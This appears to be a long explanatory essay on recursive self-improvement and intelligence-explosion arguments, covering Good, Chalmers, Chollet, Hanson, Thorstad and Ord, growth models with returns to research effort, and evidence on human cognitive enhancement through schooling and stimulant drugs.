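# Cognitive enhancement and recursive self-improvement: what happens when technology improves the people or machines that make technology

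## The argument that improving the improvers changes everything

Cognitive enhancement means raising a healthy person's mental abilities by any method, including drugs, training and genetic selection. One possible method is a cognitive implant, a device in the brain meant to improve memory, attention, reasoning or communication rather than restore a lost function. In recursive self-improvement, a system helps make a more capable successor, which in turn helps make the next. Writers mostly use that term for artificial intelligence (AI), but enhanced people could take part too. A neuroscientist with a memory implant might design a better implant, just as an AI system that writes software might write part of its successor.

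A feedback loop is a process whose output returns as one of its inputs. Such loops are common and mostly undramatic. The loop in which technology improves the people or machines that make it attracts attention because it might lead to an intelligence explosion, an acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. Recursive self-improvement need not lead to an explosion, however. The philosopher Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Forethought, 2026) uses "recursive self-improvement" for cases where humans still do almost all the work, cases where AI does all of it, and loops whose gains quickly fizzle out.

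### Good's machine and Yudkowsky's loop

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that people would never need to invent anything else, provided that the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but the argument is about what would follow if such a machine were built, so it doesn't depend on when that happens.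 It also doesn't specify how large each improvement would be or how long it would take.

In a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, MIRI (2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the argument to people as well as machines. He wrote that intelligence has always been the source of technology, so a technology that creates minds smarter than the smartest existing humans closes a loop. He gave the example of people with brain-computer interfaces, which link a brain to a computer. These people would probably use their extra intelligence to design the next generation of interfaces.

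Yudkowsky called this the core claim and distinguished it from a strong claim, that the loop runs away. In the strong claim, each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction that has gone critical. Progress would then move at the speed of transistors instead of neurons and reach superintelligence (minds orders of magnitude more powerful than human ones) before it met physical limits. One can accept the core claim and reject the strong one. If each improvement triggered on average only half of another, improvements would still feed into further improvements, but the total gain would be finite.

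The post also distinguished this school from two others that use the word "singularity". In one, represented by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, technological change feeds on itself and so accelerates along smooth, usually exponential curves, which allow fairly precise forecasts. An overview on the discussion site LessWrong gives 2045 as his date for the singularity.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that existing models of the future will stop working once greater-than-human intelligence arrives. He listed four ways this could happen: computers that "wake up", large networks that do the same, interfaces so intimate that their users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human intellect. He expected greater-than-human intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030. He also thought that amplifying human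 intelligence was very likely easier than building pure AI, because in humans the hardest development problems have already been solved.

Yudkowsky drew these distinctions because the strong versions contradict one another. Someone who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to make predictions about 2099 is assuming that smarter designers will neither change the trend nor make the future unpredictable. Decades of smooth progress in computing are therefore evidence for Kurzweil's view but provide little evidence about the strong claim, since humans did all the designing.

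### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out Good's reasoning as numbered premises, so that opponents would have to say which step they reject. In the terms of Chalmers, a philosopher, the argument runs as follows:

1. *Equivalence.* There will be AI, meaning a system at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. *Extension.* If there is AI, there will soon be AI+, a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
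3. *Amplification.* If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++, a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.
4. *Conclusion.* There will be AI++.

"Soon" here means within decades. Each line also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything, such as a war, a lack of interest or a ban, that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems.

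Chalmers counted a person with a powerful enough implant as AI+, because part of that person's mind is artificial. With enhanced people, the argument can therefore start from the extension premise, without human-level AI first. That premise depends on an extendible method, his term for one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible, whereas he thought that programming, machine learning and artificial evolution probably were. He expected brain enhancement to be at best a first stage, because a biological core limits speed and the brain's architecture perhaps also limits the kinds of thinking that are possible.

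The argument depends mostly on the amplification premise. Let *G* be a capacity such as intelligence, and let *G′* be the highest level of *G* that a given mind can build into another. People can start the series if their *G′* is higher than their own *G*. Suppose the first system they build has δ times their *G*. If raising *G* by some ratio always raises *G′* by at least that ratio, then that system can build one with at least δ times its own *G*, and so on. A hundredfold increase takes log 100 / log δ generations, which rounds up to 49 if each generation gains ten per cent and 7 if each generation doubles the capacity. *G* could also be programming ability, which helps answer critics who deny that intelligence is a single measurable thing.

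That derivation assumes the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The thesis doesn't specify how long each generation takes. Forty-nine generations take about five centuries if each lasts ten years, and about four years if each lasts a month. Chalmers gets "soon" from a separate assumption, that AI+ will run on hardware much faster than a brain. No comparable assumption is available for implants, which need surgery and clinical trials. Ord calls the time for one round of improvement the generation time, and argues that it largely determines whether growth becomes explosive.

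Chalmers thought the proportionality thesis the most promising target for an opponent. It fails if intelligence has an upper limit near the human level, if intelligent systems are not especially good designers, or if returns diminish, so that a gain of 10% leads to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and the gains shrink toward zero. He replied that small differences in design ability among humans seem to have large effects, and compared Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person, who would have designed nothing important. This is thin evidence, because Turing is a single case picked for his success, and he drew on a mathematical tradition that many others had built. The thesis attracted little scrutiny at the time, and Chalmers, replying to 26 commentaries on the article, expressed mild disappointment that none had focused on it.

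Two other kinds of obstacle are separate from the proportionality thesis. First, a capacity that amplifies itself may not improve the other capacities people care about. Programming ability could increase greatly without a similar increase in the ability to cure diseases or settle conflicts. Second, those who could build the next system may decide not to, which Chalmers considered the most likely way for the process to stop.

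Different evidence bears on each premise, and it differs again between people and AI.

| Premise | Evidence for people | Evidence for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | None needed, since people are the starting point | How much of AI research AI systems can do, and with how much human help |
| Extension | Trials of drugs, training, brain stimulation and implants; studies of genetic selection | Whether successive AI systems do research tasks better |
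| Amplification | How much more research abler researchers produce; how long a new method takes to develop and test | How quickly further improvements get harder to find; limits from computing power and experiments |
| Absence of defeaters | Demand, cost and medical regulation | Pauses, regulation and shortages of hardware |

### What a qualitative shift can mean

People who say that the loop "changes everything" can mean different things. The philosophy paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* separates such claims into a quantity, accelerating growth in that quantity, and a discontinuity in human history that the growth causes. The separation is useful because evidence of growth does not establish a discontinuity. At least three different outcomes could count as such a discontinuity.

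The most modest possibility is a one-off speed-up. If implants made every researcher 20% more productive and had no further effect, five years of research would take a little over four. The gain would last and would matter a great deal over a century, but the pace of research would not keep increasing.

Self-sustaining acceleration is progress that keeps speeding up even when outside inputs such as human staff and computing power stay fixed. Chalmers illustrates its extreme form with an argument that Yudkowsky published in 1996 and later abandoned. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of the designers' working time, and the designers are AI systems running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one because the designers now think twice as fast, the next takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. The sum is correct,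 but the argument assumes that making a faster chip takes only design work. Chalmers notes that physics rules out a literal infinity, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects one. An intelligence explosion in the ordinary sense requires only that the acceleration last long enough to fit years of progress into months.

The remaining possibility is that minds become different in kind. Vinge called a human-level mind that merely runs faster "weakly superhuman", and asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years of living as a dog. If it would not, speed alone does not produce "strong" superhumanity. Science could also accelerate without a new kind of mind, or the reverse. A million copies of an ordinary AI researcher could speed up science enormously without having a thought that a person could not follow. One person with a very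 unusual implant could have such thoughts without changing the pace of science.

Growth rates cannot settle whether a difference in kind has occurred, and past gaps in understanding can mislead us about it. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky remarks that a person from 1517 who saw the design of an air conditioner would not recognise it as a way to cool a house, because nobody then knew how temperature depends on pressure. He uses this to illustrate how a greater intelligence might look to a lesser one. But people in 1517 had the same brains as people now, so the gap in his example came from five centuries of shared knowledge.

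### The objection that the loop has always been running

The oldest objection is that writing, science and computers all make people better at inventing things, including better tools for thought, yet no intelligence explosion followed. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras software library, made this case in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, which Yudkowsky quotes at length in his reply. Chollet argues that problem-solving ability resides mainly in a civilisation's external tools, so the recursive loop has been running for a very long time and better brains would not change its character. Manufacturing robots likewise help make better manufacturing robots, and money helps investors make more money. In the podcast interview *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, Chollet accepts that recursive self-improvement is real but argues that it does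 not explode, because improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck, the step that limits the whole.

Chollet (2012) had already built a small model of the idea in *The Singularity is not coming*. In the model, a scientific field has 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers arrive one after another and take the best set they have the resources to make. Averaged over 100 trials, the first researcher earned 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246. Exponentially growing resources would offset the decline and yield roughly linear progress, which Chollet believes matches the history of science. A self-improving AI with fixed resources would slow towards a standstill.

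The model shows that such a loop can fade, but it is weak evidence that a real one would. Chollet says he chose the random distributions because he had no data. He also assumed a finite stock of discoveries with geometrically shrinking impact, which caps the AI's total speed-up in advance. He allows that progress could be exponential at first if the stock of big discoveries is large, and an explosion might require only that this early phase last long enough.

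The economist Robin Hanson found a historical test case. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the arguments he and Yudkowsky had about the subject on a blog in 2008. Hanson asked readers to imagine a company, UberTool, that develops tools for improving one another and keeps them to itself until it can undercut most industries. He suggested that the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart came closest to doing this. Engelbart's 1962 report *Augmenting Human Intellect* proposed using computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools for thought. His team then built such tools and used them in its own work. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals.

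Engelbart was right about the tools, but his team still did not take off. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson argues that effective tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. Engelbart's case is good evidence against a small group racing ahead of everyone else, but weaker evidence against acceleration across a whole economy. Hanson himself counts up to three episodes of mutual improvement that substantially raised the world's growth rate.

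Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop had too little of what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work or a change in its own structure. Hanson replied that he was not sure he understood the term, and that he did not see why AIs should have more of a cumulative advantage than human teams with tools. How much a tool speeds up the making of its successor depends on the share of the work it does. A tool that did a tenth of the work instantly would make the whole job only 1.11 times as fast, because the other nine tenths would take as long as before. A tool that did nine tenths instantly would make the job ten times as fast. Engelbart's tools sped up text handling and document sharing, but his engineers still had to do the thinking.

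In his 2017 reply, Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to AI research. He guessed that computer processors a thousand times as fast would probably speed it up by a factor of 5 at most, whereas researchers whose brains ran a thousand times as fast might speed it up by a factor of 50. Both numbers are intuitions, but the ranking is plausible if research involves more thinking than computing. He also pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go in three days and surpassed everything human players had learned. That result counts against the idea that accumulated human knowledge sets a ceiling. But the result is a poor guide to the speed of research, because a computer can play and score millions of games of Go by itself, and few scientific questions can be tested that way.

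This share differs between people and AI. An implant improves one contributor to a project that also needs surgeons, volunteers, regulators and years of follow-up, so its share of the work on the next implant is likely to stay small. AI developers already use AI systems to write code and run experiments for the next systems, and Ord reports that the leading companies talk of handing over more and more of the work. Even if AI systems did all of it, an explosion would not be guaranteed, because progress can slow down if each improvement takes more effort to find than the one before, as in Chollet's model.

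## When a self-improving loop speeds up and when it fades

The loop fades in Chollet's model because he gave it a finite stock of discoveries, whereas Good assumed that each machine would design a better one. In a more general model from economics, the loop can speed up or fade, depending on how much researchers duplicate one another's work and how quickly ideas get harder to find.

### Jones's equation

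The economist Charles Jones introduced the model in 1995 to explain economic growth. Let A be the level of a technology and L the number of people working to improve it. The speed at which the technology improves is

dA/dt = k × L^λ × A^(1−β)

where k is a constant for the productivity of each researcher.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. But people working at the same time repeat some of each other's work and spend time coordinating, so λ is usually below 1. With λ at 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.5 times as fast.

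The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate, k × L^λ / A^β. If β is above zero, a team of fixed size achieves slower percentage growth as the technology advances. With β at 0.4, the same team would achieve about a third of the percentage growth once the technology was 16 times as advanced.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues looked for this pattern in a range of industries, products and firms, and found that research effort was rising substantially while research productivity was falling sharply. Doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, cites a steeper decline in medicine. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars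 of research spending yielded more than 40 approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.

These figures show that β is above zero, but a loop can still speed up, depending on how large β is compared with λ. The percentage growth rate holds steady only if L^λ rises as fast as A^β, so each doubling of research effort supports λ/β doublings of the technology. This ratio is the returns to research effort, r. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that when growth is steady, r equals the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research effort.

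If chip density doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it doubled about 21 times. Research effort grew 18-fold, or about four doublings, so density doubled about five times for each doubling of effort (r was about 5). Chip research therefore had a high return to effort, even though it is the standard example of ideas getting harder to find.

### When the technology does the research

If the number of researchers is fixed and β is above zero, Jones's equation gives slower than exponential growth. Jones attributed the steady growth of modern economies to population growth, which kept adding researchers. AI might add them much faster, because better AI software increases the supply of research labour.

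Suppose that AI systems do all the research on AI, and let A be their algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability. A fixed stock of computing power C then supplies an amount of labour L = C × A. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = k × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

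Because C is fixed, only A changes on the right-hand side. Its exponent, p, is 1 + λ − β. The percentage growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). As A rises, this rate rises if λ is larger than β (equivalently, if r is above 1), falls if λ is smaller than β, and stays constant if they are equal.

Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the letter r for the exponent called p here, so its r is not the r used in this report. In this report's notation, r and p cross 1 at the same point but differ everywhere else. For example, a loop with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4 has an r of 1.5 and a p of 1.2.

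Ord also notes that this models an efficiency or labour explosion, since the AI researchers become more numerous but not more intelligent. He treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

Each doubling requires a gain proportional to A, made at a speed proportional to A^p, so it takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. Suppose λ is 0.6 and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. If β is 0.4, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last, and the infinite series of doublings takes about 3.9 years in total. If β is 0.8, then r is 0.75 and p is 0.8, and each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last.

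| Total gain in efficiency | r = 1.5 (β = 0.4) | r = 1 (β = 0.6) | r = 0.75 (β = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-fold (5 doublings) | 1.9 years | 2.5 years | 3.4 years |
| About 1,000-fold (10 doublings) | 2.9 years | 5 years | 10 years |
| About 1,000,000-fold (20 doublings) | 3.6 years | 10 years | 50 years |
| Unlimited | 3.9 years | Never | Never |

The loops are hard to tell apart early on. The second doubling takes a little over five months in the fastest case and a little under seven in the slowest, and noise in measurements of AI progress could easily hide that difference.

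A fading loop can still be very useful. Suppose β is 0.8, the first doubling takes six months, and a fixed human workforce does all the research. Each doubling would then take 1.74 times as long as the last, and a thousandfold gain would take about 170 years. With AI supplying the labour, the same gain would take 10 years, even though the loop slows down throughout.

No real process could follow the r = 1.5 curve to its end. The 40th doubling would take less than a day and the 60th little more than an hour, which is too short to run and check most experiments. Before that point, something the equation leaves out would limit the growth. Thorstad's example is a well-known 1960 model that extrapolated the accelerating growth of world population to infinity by 2026. Population growth slowed instead, and forecasters now expect the total to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

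But an intelligence explosion in the ordinary sense doesn't require the curve to reach its end. With r at 1.5, the first thousandfold gain takes almost three years and the next takes less than nine months, an acceleration that would matter even if the process stopped there.

### Loops with several links

Assuming that L = C × A makes the loop very short. In most real loops, an improvement passes through several steps before it affects the next improvement. Cunningham and colleagues describe each step by its elasticity, the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1%. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. When several loops run at once, their strengths add up, and progress accelerates by itself if the total is above 1.

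The equation above has two loops. In the first, existing technology directly affects the search for new technology, with an elasticity of 1 − β. In the second, existing technology supplies research labour. The labour grows in proportion to the technology, and what it achieves has an elasticity of λ with respect to the labour. The two loops add up to p = 1 − β + λ.

Loops with more steps are often weaker. Suppose that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency makes AI systems 0.8% more capable, and that a 1% gain in capability adds 0.5% to research effort. A 1% gain in efficiency then adds only 0.4% to research effort (0.8 × 0.5), so the loop would need an r above 2.5 to speed up, instead of above 1.

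The same rule applies to cognitive implants, but the equation L = C × A does not, because making an implant twice as good doesn't double the number of neuroscientists. A better implant has to make its users more able, and they then have to speed up research on implants, much of which involves surgery and waiting for results. If a 1% improvement in the implant added 0.1% to the research effort, r would have to be above 10 for the loop to speed up.

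Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow from a machine that could design better machines. His premises establish that such a loop would exist and that machines could do all the work in it, but not that its strength would be above 1. Cunningham and colleagues argue against Good that full automation may not lead to an explosion if ideas get harder to find quickly enough or if some other input becomes a bottleneck. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. By their rough calibration, today's AI loop is below the threshold but getting stronger.

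Elasticities can also change as the process goes on, so a loop can speed up for a while and then fade. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. In their example, an AI system depends on two algorithms, and AI is good at improving only the first. The system's total compute is the sum of what the two algorithms use. If they start out using the same amount, a 1% improvement in the first makes the whole system about 0.5% more efficient. Once the first uses a ninth as much compute as the second, another 1% improvement in it makes the system only 0.1% more efficient. Even if the first used no compute at all, the system would be only twice as efficient as at the start. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where people can easily check the results, as in making finished models run faster, and less in designing new architectures.

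*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) derives a similar threshold in a different way, using a reproduction number for AI research much like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease. This number is the strength of the feedback that survives the whole development process, divided by the rate at which further progress becomes harder. A small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1, and its effect fades if the number is below 1.

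In Burtsev's basic model, hiring more people or buying more computers speeds up progress without changing the reproduction number. Rapid progress is therefore poor evidence that a loop is amplifying itself, because a large enough budget can also produce it. A loop that has just crossed the threshold may also progress at an ordinary pace at first.

Burtsev extends the model to several organisations that learn from each other. Suppose each of two laboratories has a reproduction number of 0.7 on its own, and improvements passing from each to the other contribute another 0.4. Together they have a reproduction number of 1.1, so they could sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone. This fits Hanson's view that Engelbart's small team lacked the wider community that useful tools depend on. It also means that measurements inside a single company could miss an acceleration across the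 industry.

### Why the length of a turn matters

In the equation with exponent p, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date, so its graph approaches a vertical line, or asymptote. Ord shows that this result comes partly from the choice of equation and partly from treating improvement as continuous.

If the speed of improvement is some function of A, written f(A), then each small gain takes a time equal to its size divided by f(A). There is an asymptote if these times add up to a finite total as A goes to infinity, and none otherwise. For f(A) = A log A the total is infinite, yet A still grows faster than any exponential. If A starts at 10, it might reach 100 after one period, 10,000 after two and 100 million after three.

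Ord thinks this form is plausible if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution grows with the logarithm of A, because researchers benefit slightly from each other's work. Kurzweil earlier preferred the same form because it avoids infinity. But if improvement is continuous, only a narrow range of functions behaves this way, and a little duplicated effort would push a loop out of that range.

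Real improvement comes in steps, and this makes a much bigger difference. Developers have to build and test a new AI system before it can help with the next one. If the time each step takes (the generation time) always stays above some minimum greater than zero, only a finite number of steps fit into any finite period. Each step adds a finite amount, so the total is also finite, however large the gains become.

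Suppose each turn of the loop with r = 1.5 takes six months, and progress during a turn depends only on how efficient the AI systems were at its start. The continuous equation reaches infinity after about 3.9 years. With six-month turns, efficiency rises about 260-fold in four years and about 2,700-fold in five. Growth still accelerates, but efficiency never becomes infinite.

Ord proves that an asymptote requires both that generation times shrink fast enough for infinitely many turns to fit into a finite period and that the gains add up to more than any fixed limit. If the generation time shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of turns so far, there is no asymptote even if the gains per turn are extremely large. If it shrinks slightly faster, in proportion to 1/n^1.01, there is an asymptote even if the gains shrink in proportion to 1/n.

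Researchers often track the doubling time instead, which combines the length of a turn with the size of the gain. It can fall towards zero even if each turn takes the same time, because each turn brings more doublings. Ord therefore suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times. In Chalmers's example, AI designers keep doubling their own speed, which reaches infinity because the turns themselves get shorter. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff had published a version of this example in 1985.

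Burtsev's model gives a similar limit for the speed of amplification. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a one-year development cycle, a small improvement takes at least about 1.7 years to double its effect, however much effort goes into research. Shortening the cycle to six months halves that minimum.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some turns of the loop are short, such as rewriting the software that surrounds a fixed model, but they affect only a small part of what makes an AI system better at research. In a path he finds plausible, each turn improves the system by a constant factor. Growth starts as exponential at the pace of human research, and its rate rises as AI shortens each turn. Once the turns can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, then levels off as the systems approach some ceiling.

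Such a path could still be fast and dangerous without an asymptote. If AI made research ten times as fast and then sped it up no further, each year would bring as much progress as a decade did before.

### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

Thorstad argues against the claim that the intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. But he argues that such an extraordinary claim about growth needs strong evidence, and he gives four reasons to doubt it: good ideas get harder to find, a single bottleneck can slow the whole process, resources and physical laws set limits, and intelligence rises more slowly than the computing power behind it.

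His point about ideas is correct, but the condition r > 1 already accounts for it. Thorstad argues that even a small decline in research productivity becomes very large when compounded over many cycles. In a self-improving loop, however, labour compounds too, so the outcome depends on whether it grows faster than productivity falls. In the example with r at 1.5, ten doublings of efficiency cut the percentage growth from a given amount of effective effort to a sixteenth. Effective effort rises 64-fold, even after allowing for duplication, so progress ends up four times as fast. If β is 0.8 instead, productivity falls to 1/256 and progress ends up at a quarter of its original speed. Thorstad acknowledges that several models of explosive growth already include diminishing returns, and he doesn't present this objection as decisive by itself.

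The same issue affects Thorstad's criticism of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom set the rate of improvement equal to design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. He assumed that roughly constant effort had been doubling computer capacity every 18 months. On that assumption, recalcitrance falls as fast as intelligence rises, and the intelligence of a machine that improves itself reaches infinity in 18 months. Thorstad replies that the effort rose 18-fold and concludes that recalcitrance has been increasing.

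Thorstad is right about the history, but his conclusion doesn't follow if we measure capacity by chip density. The effort needed for each doubling rose 18-fold from 1971 to 2014, but a doubling in 2014 added about 3 million times as many transistors to a chip of a given size as one in 1971, so the effort per added transistor fell by a factor of more than 100,000. If no research effort is duplicated (λ = 1), correcting Bostrom's assumption lowers the exponent p from 2 to about 1.8, which is still well above 1.

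Thorstad's conclusion also depends on his claim that intelligence rises more slowly than hardware capacity. He cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reserves, where exponential increases in computing power brought at best linear gains in performance. If each equal step in intelligence requires a doubling of hardware capacity, then the effort per step has risen 18-fold, and Bostrom's loop fades.

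Ord explains why the chess and Go results are less informative than they look. Players' strength in these games is usually given as an Elo rating, which is logarithmic. When a rating rises by the same number of points each year, the odds of beating a fixed opponent multiply by the same factor each year, so the same progress is linear in rating and exponential in odds. This applies to games but not to weather prediction, where the measure isn't logarithmic.

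A loop based on efficiency avoids some of this difficulty because it doesn't require a measure of intelligence. Doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. But more researchers of the same ability would add little if the next advance needs an idea that none of them could have.

The condition also clarifies Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that design ability rises at least in step with intelligence. If every AI system can build a successor twice as capable as itself, the thesis is satisfied, but r could still be 0.75, with each successor taking 15% longer to build than the last. The thesis rules out a fading loop only if the generation time stays constant or falls. Chalmers's argument therefore depends on his separate assumption about fast hardware more than it first appears to.

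Thorstad adds that Chalmers's comparison between Turing and an average person confuses intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer, and the gap in design ability may have been huge. The example also comes from the earliest days of computing, before researchers had used up the easy discoveries, so it can't show whether proportional gains would continue through many rounds of self-improvement.

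Ord's results support that last objection. Whether a process reaches an asymptote depends on its whole course, so no measurement over a limited range can prove that it will. But the same reasoning limits what sceptics can infer from past declines in research productivity. Ord treats an elasticity above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as some evidence against it, and he adds that the trend matters too.

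Thorstad's objections about bottlenecks and physical limits remain even if r is high, because r describes the returns to research effort, and a bottleneck can stop more AI labour from producing more effective effort. These obstacles make growth through many orders of magnitude much harder to defend than growth through a few. But a shorter acceleration could matter a great deal. If r stayed at 1.5 for ten doublings and then fell below 1, the result would fall short of the hypothesis that Thorstad rejects, but at the pace in the example, efficiency would still rise a thousandfold in under three years.

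## Ways of raising human intelligence and what each has been shown to do

For people, the self-improvement loop can begin only if some method makes researchers better at thinking. Most researchers are healthy adults with long educations, so they may gain little from a treatment that restores memory after a brain injury, or from extra schooling that helps teenagers who would otherwise have left school at 14. Few trials of any method have tested healthy, highly educated adults.

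### What intelligence tests measure

An intelligence test sets a range of tasks, such as finding the rule behind a series of shapes, defining words and repeating digits backwards. People who do well on one task tend to do well on the others. Psychologists use the term general intelligence, or *g*, for what the tasks have in common, and place it at the top of a hierarchy, above narrower abilities such as memory and vocabulary. *Students' intelligence test results after six and sixteen months of irregular schooling* cites the psychologist Linda Gottfredson's definition of intelligence as the ability to reason, plan, think abstractly and learn from experience. She distinguishes it from book learning and from skill at taking tests.

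Psychologists also distinguish fluid abilities, such as reasoning about unfamiliar problems, from crystallised ones, the knowledge and skills people accumulate. A method can raise one without the other. Someone who practises repeating digits will get better at it but may not get better at designing an experiment.

An IQ score is a ranking. Test makers scale the results so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation (a measure of how widely people differ) is 15. Five extra points would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd. The scale has no natural zero, so someone with an IQ of 120 isn't 20% more intelligent than someone with an IQ of 100. Nobody can therefore convert an IQ gain directly into the percentage change in intelligence that an elasticity requires.

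### Schooling

Schooling has the strongest evidence of any method. *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 142 estimates from 42 datasets covering more than 600,000 people and found that an extra year of education raises IQ by roughly 1 to 5 points.

The difficulty for such research is that abler children tend to stay in school longer, so a simple comparison would exaggerate the effect. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* describes the three designs that the meta-analysis used to get around this:

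- Some studies compared children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school. These children are almost the same age, but one group has had a year more of school. The average gain was 5.23 points.
- Others used laws that made children stay in basic education longer. The average gain was 2.06 points per year.
- The rest tested people before and after further study and adjusted for the earlier score. These mostly concerned higher education, and the average gain was 1.20 points per year.

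The last design is the weakest because an early test measures ability imperfectly, and adjusting for its score doesn't remove all of the earlier difference between people. Those who went on to university may already have been more able than their scores indicated. The estimated effect of higher education shrinks when the formal model accounts for this.

A reform in Norway gives one of the cleaner estimates of how much schooling raises IQ. Between 1955 and 1972 the government raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, at different times in different areas. All young men took an IQ test when they entered military service at 19, so economists could compare men from areas that had changed with men from areas that had not. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* reports a gain of 3.7 points per year of schooling, from a sample of more than 100,000 men.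 *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* instead used inherited genetic differences as a natural experiment and estimated a gain of 0.16 standard deviations per year, or about 2.4 points.

It is less clear which abilities the extra points reflect. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* suggests that schooling could strengthen reasoning as well as knowledge, because it teaches useful strategies and puts heavy demands on working memory, the ability to hold and manipulate information for a few seconds. However, *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* reports that among people followed from childhood to old age, more education was associated with better results on particular tests but not with higher *g*.

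More education would do little to raise researchers' intelligence. They have usually had about 20 years of it already, and the estimated gain from university study is the smallest and most disputed. Extending basic schooling in countries where children leave early could still enlarge the pool of people able to do research.

### Stimulants and modafinil

Methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, treats attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. It slows the removal of the signalling chemicals dopamine and noradrenaline from the gaps between neurons. Modafinil helps people stay awake, and doctors prescribe it for narcolepsy, a disorder that causes sudden sleepiness. Healthy people also take these drugs in the hope of thinking better.

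Drugs have small effects on cognition in healthy adults. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) pooled placebo-controlled trials of single doses. Methylphenidate improved performance by 0.21 standard deviations overall, with larger effects on recall and sustained attention. Modafinil improved it by 0.12, and the stimulant d-amphetamine had no reliable effect. On an IQ-like scale, 0.21 standard deviations would be about 3 points, but the tests covered attention and memory more than reasoning. The effect also lasts only until the drug wears off.

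*Pills or Push-Ups?* reported that an earlier meta-analysis had put the effect of methylphenidate on memory at 1.4 standard deviations, which would be obvious in everyday life. It nevertheless concluded that drugs were no more effective than computer training, exercise or sleep. *The impact of neuroscience on society* noted that amphetamine and methylphenidate helped learning mainly when researchers tested people after a delay, which suggests that the drugs affect memory storage more than reasoning.

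*Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants* compared methylphenidate, modafinil and caffeine with placebo in healthy men. Methylphenidate improved memory a day after learning, caffeine improved sustained attention, and modafinil had no significant effect on any test. *Methylphenidate as a cognitive enhancer in healthy young people* found that a range of doses had no effect on any cognitive test, though the volunteers reported feeling better. Many of the volunteers scored near-perfectly on the attention tests without the drug, so those tests could hardly have detected an improvement.

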